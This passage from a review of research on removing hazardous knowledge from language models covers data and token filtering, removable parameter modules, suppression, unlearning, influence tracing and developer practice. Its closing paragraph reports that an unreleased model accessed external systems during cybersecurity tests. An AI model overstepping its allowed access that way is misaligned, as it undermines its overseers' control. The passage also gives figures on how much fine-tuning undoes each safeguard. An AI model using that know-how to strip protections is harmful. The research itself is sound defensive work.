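The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted this far better than models protected only by later training, whose protection usually fails within a few hundred steps. But the attack took just 17 hours on two processors, so O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, not paying for computation.

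*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose a small fine-tuned classifier. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's apparent knowledge (2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance). It did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, prose or code. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result is a weak guide to much larger models.

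One finding by Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model on its output. A large model given written instructions classified the test documents most accurately, but adding it as a second filtering step slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training text.

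O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the removed subjects to the final training stage. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because even false text on the subject helped them guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

### What filters miss

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The 2% it misses can matter a lot for a single fact. Suppose 500 passages state the fact and the filter removes 98% of them, leaving ten. According to the curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to a small model trained on Wikipedia, the chance that the model ranks the right answer first would fall from 58% to 34%. The chance would be 12% for a fact that never appeared, so the filter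 would remove only about half of the advantage that the model gained from the passages.

The curve won't hold exactly for other models. The passages that remain after filtering are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a filter is more likely to miss a fact when it appears in another language, under an unusual name, or in a single sentence of a document about something else.

Short passages can be enough to teach a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their most effective version replaced every token that a classifier judged medical with a placeholder, which the model did not learn to predict.

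A token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering documents instead of tokens was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly, and the researchers saw no effect on more distant subjects.

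Researchers disagree about whether filtering gets easier or harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because earlier research suggests that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models and datasets grow. Both may be right, since Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with unfiltered training at the same scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend to Rathi and Radford's in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but the larger filtered models still knew more about the removed subject than the smaller ones did. Comparison with an unfiltered model therefore doesn't establish whether a filtered model knows a particular fact, which is what a developer worried about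 that fact needs to know.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. To keep a model from learning a single fact, removing all texts on the subject is probably more reliable than removing only the passages that state the fact, because a model can sometimes infer it from related texts. But removing the whole subject also removes more harmless knowledge.

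### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a training monitor's alarm is genuine, the developer can stop the run, load a checkpoint from before the model trained on the fact, remove the passages that state it, and resume. This wastes the computation done since that checkpoint. In the earlier example, the model trains on Ilse Varnholt's hometown every 5,000 steps and the alarm comes at the fourth exposure, so the developer would lose at least 15,000 steps, or about 14 hours of training at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' run.

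If the alarm comes this early, the developer may not need to go back. After four exposures, the model gives Tromsø a probability of only about 2%. Experiments by Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that much of this gain will fade as training continues if the developer removes the remaining passages from the upcoming training text.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is more useful when the model has just learned the fact from a few passages close together, as can happen in fine-tuning or the final stage of pretraining. It works badly when many passages each contributed a little. Suppose 85 passages, spread over the whole run, each raised the log probability of Tromsø by 0.1, from −9.2 to −0.7, with no forgetting. Returning to a checkpoint just before the last passage lowers the probability of Tromsø only from 50% to 45%. To undo the whole gain, the developer would have to retrain the model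 from the beginning on filtered text, as Kandpal and colleagues did in their study of trivia questions.

### Finding the responsible text

Before removing the responsible passages, the developer has to find them. The developer can search for text that mentions both the subject and the answer, perhaps with an entity index like the one in *LMEnt*, or estimate each passage's influence, which is how much training on it changed the model's answer.

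Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared these approaches on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. Their influence method, TrackStar, relies on gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a slight change in each parameter would affect the model's ability to predict that text. TrackStar processes each training passage m, and a question q with its answer, as follows:

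1. Calculate the gradient.
2. Divide each number by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
3. Compress the list to 65,536 numbers and reduce the patterns that are common to all questions of this kind.
4. Rescale the list to a length of 1, which gives g(m) for the passage and g(q) for the question.

The estimated influence is

influence(m, q) = g(m) · g(q)

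The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. If each list had only two numbers, with g(m) = (0.6, 0.8) and g(q) = (1, 0), the influence would be 0.6. An influence of 1, the maximum, means that training on the passage would push the parameters in the same direction as training on the fact. An influence of 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

The researchers tested 5,415 facts. A text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten results included such a passage for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model. When the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, the probability of the right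 answer rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.8 with the text search's.

Some influential passages only help the model guess the fact, such as one that mentioned a man was born in Amsterdam when the question was about his native language, Dutch. Others seem to be noise, such as a podcast page about comics and gaming that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. A developer who removed every statement of Varnholt's hometown might still leave text that makes Tromsø a likely guess, such as pages about other people called Varnholt in northern Norway. Removing the most influential passages instead could delete harmless text and leave some direct statements of the fact.

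The experiment also measured the effect of adding a passage at the end of training rather than removing it from the run. If a model learned a fact early, the passages that taught it may have small gradients by the final checkpoint and therefore rank low. A developer investigating an alarm would do better to use gradients from checkpoints near the time of the alarm.

Doing this for the whole training text would mean calculating a gradient for every passage, which takes roughly as much computation as training on the text once. The compressed gradients in this study also filled 87 terabytes. The developer could avoid most of this computation and storage by examining only the batches used after the last checkpoint that showed no sign of the fact, but would miss any earlier exposures.

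### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer can also decide before training which parameters will store knowledge of a dangerous subject, then delete those parameters afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this by controlling which parts of a network each piece of text can change.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The treatment of each article then depended on its label:

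- **Biology.** The whole network predicts the text, but only the reserved parameters change.
- **Not biology.** The reserved parameters are switched off, and the others learn to manage without them.
- **No label.** The whole network trains as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. This left the model with less knowledge of biology than filtering did, for the same performance on other subjects. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

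The method's main advantage is that it can tolerate missing labels. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text about that subject also tends to change them more than the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove knowledge of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

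Roland and colleagues took a similar approach but gave each dangerous subject its own module of extra neurons. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Since each module can be present or absent, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, and a developer could give vetted virologists a version that others can't use. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as filtering did. When the researchers discarded half the labels, deleting modules removed more knowledge than filtering did. But they discarded the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the documents that are hardest to recognise.

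According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any production model, and some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate. The method is also of little use against an unexpected fact, because the developer has to choose the subjects before training. Deleting a module to remove one fact would also remove everything else in it.

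### Training against the subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training text. After every 50 normal training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the true next tokens in those documents less probable.

They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

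| Protection | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the protection about 20 times harder to undo than filtering documents alone. But undoing it still took only 2 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model trained on. With longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one, so the extra protection was temporary.

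O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, while the study in the table measured how well models predicted medical papers. A model can get better at predicting these papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning many facts. So although the figures in the table look far worse than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, the two results are not directly comparable.

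### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge from a finished model. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector and tries to keep its activations on other text the same. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject. This could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still in the parameters but no longer affects the model's answers.

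Fine-tuning can help distinguish these possibilities. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU needed only 50 steps of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained without the articles labelled as biology needed 325 steps, and the model with its reserved parameters deleted needed 350. Roland and colleagues saw a similarly strong recovery with MaxEnt, another unlearning method.

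A fast recovery doesn't quite prove that the model had kept the knowledge, because it could be relearning the subject from the fine-tuning text. O'Brien and colleagues provide better evidence by fine-tuning models on general Wikipedia text with little connection to hazardous biology. Models treated with circuit breaking, the method that changes activations on harmful requests, quickly regained their hazardous knowledge. The filtered models gained none from the same text, so the treated models must have kept the knowledge in their parameters.

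Hiding knowledge can still be useful. An attacker needs a model's parameters to fine-tune it freely, so unlearning protects a model that runs only on its developer's servers better than one that anyone can download. Circuit breaking also made models worse at using hazardous information in a prompt, which filtering can't do. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

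### What developers do in practice

Developers use some of these methods but disclose few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation for a model with public parameters mentions a filter for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, called AI companies "incredibly secretive". O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned such filters by 2025, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

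The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal data from the model's training text. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

Large developers also test their models for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published policies by the research organisation METR, reports that these tests typically take place during training and before and after deployment. A commitment to test "during training" could mean one test in a whole run or one every 1,000 steps, and only frequent tests would help show when a model learned something.

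The thresholds in these policies depend on what a model can help someone do, not on whether it has learned a particular fact. In 2025, for example, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people who have basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "high capability" in biology and chemistry.

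A test of this kind would probably detect the learning too late for a developer to undo it by returning to a recent checkpoint. By the time a model can give substantial help with a dangerous subject, it has probably learned many relevant facts from text spread over much of the training run. The developer could then restrict access to the model, try unlearning, or train again on filtered text.

Legal requirements now influence these policies too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The framework's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. This doesn't commit OpenAI to testing every checkpoint saved during pretraining, since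 most are never deployed. OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

Developers sometimes stop training for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was responding to that behavior rather than to a fact the model had learned.
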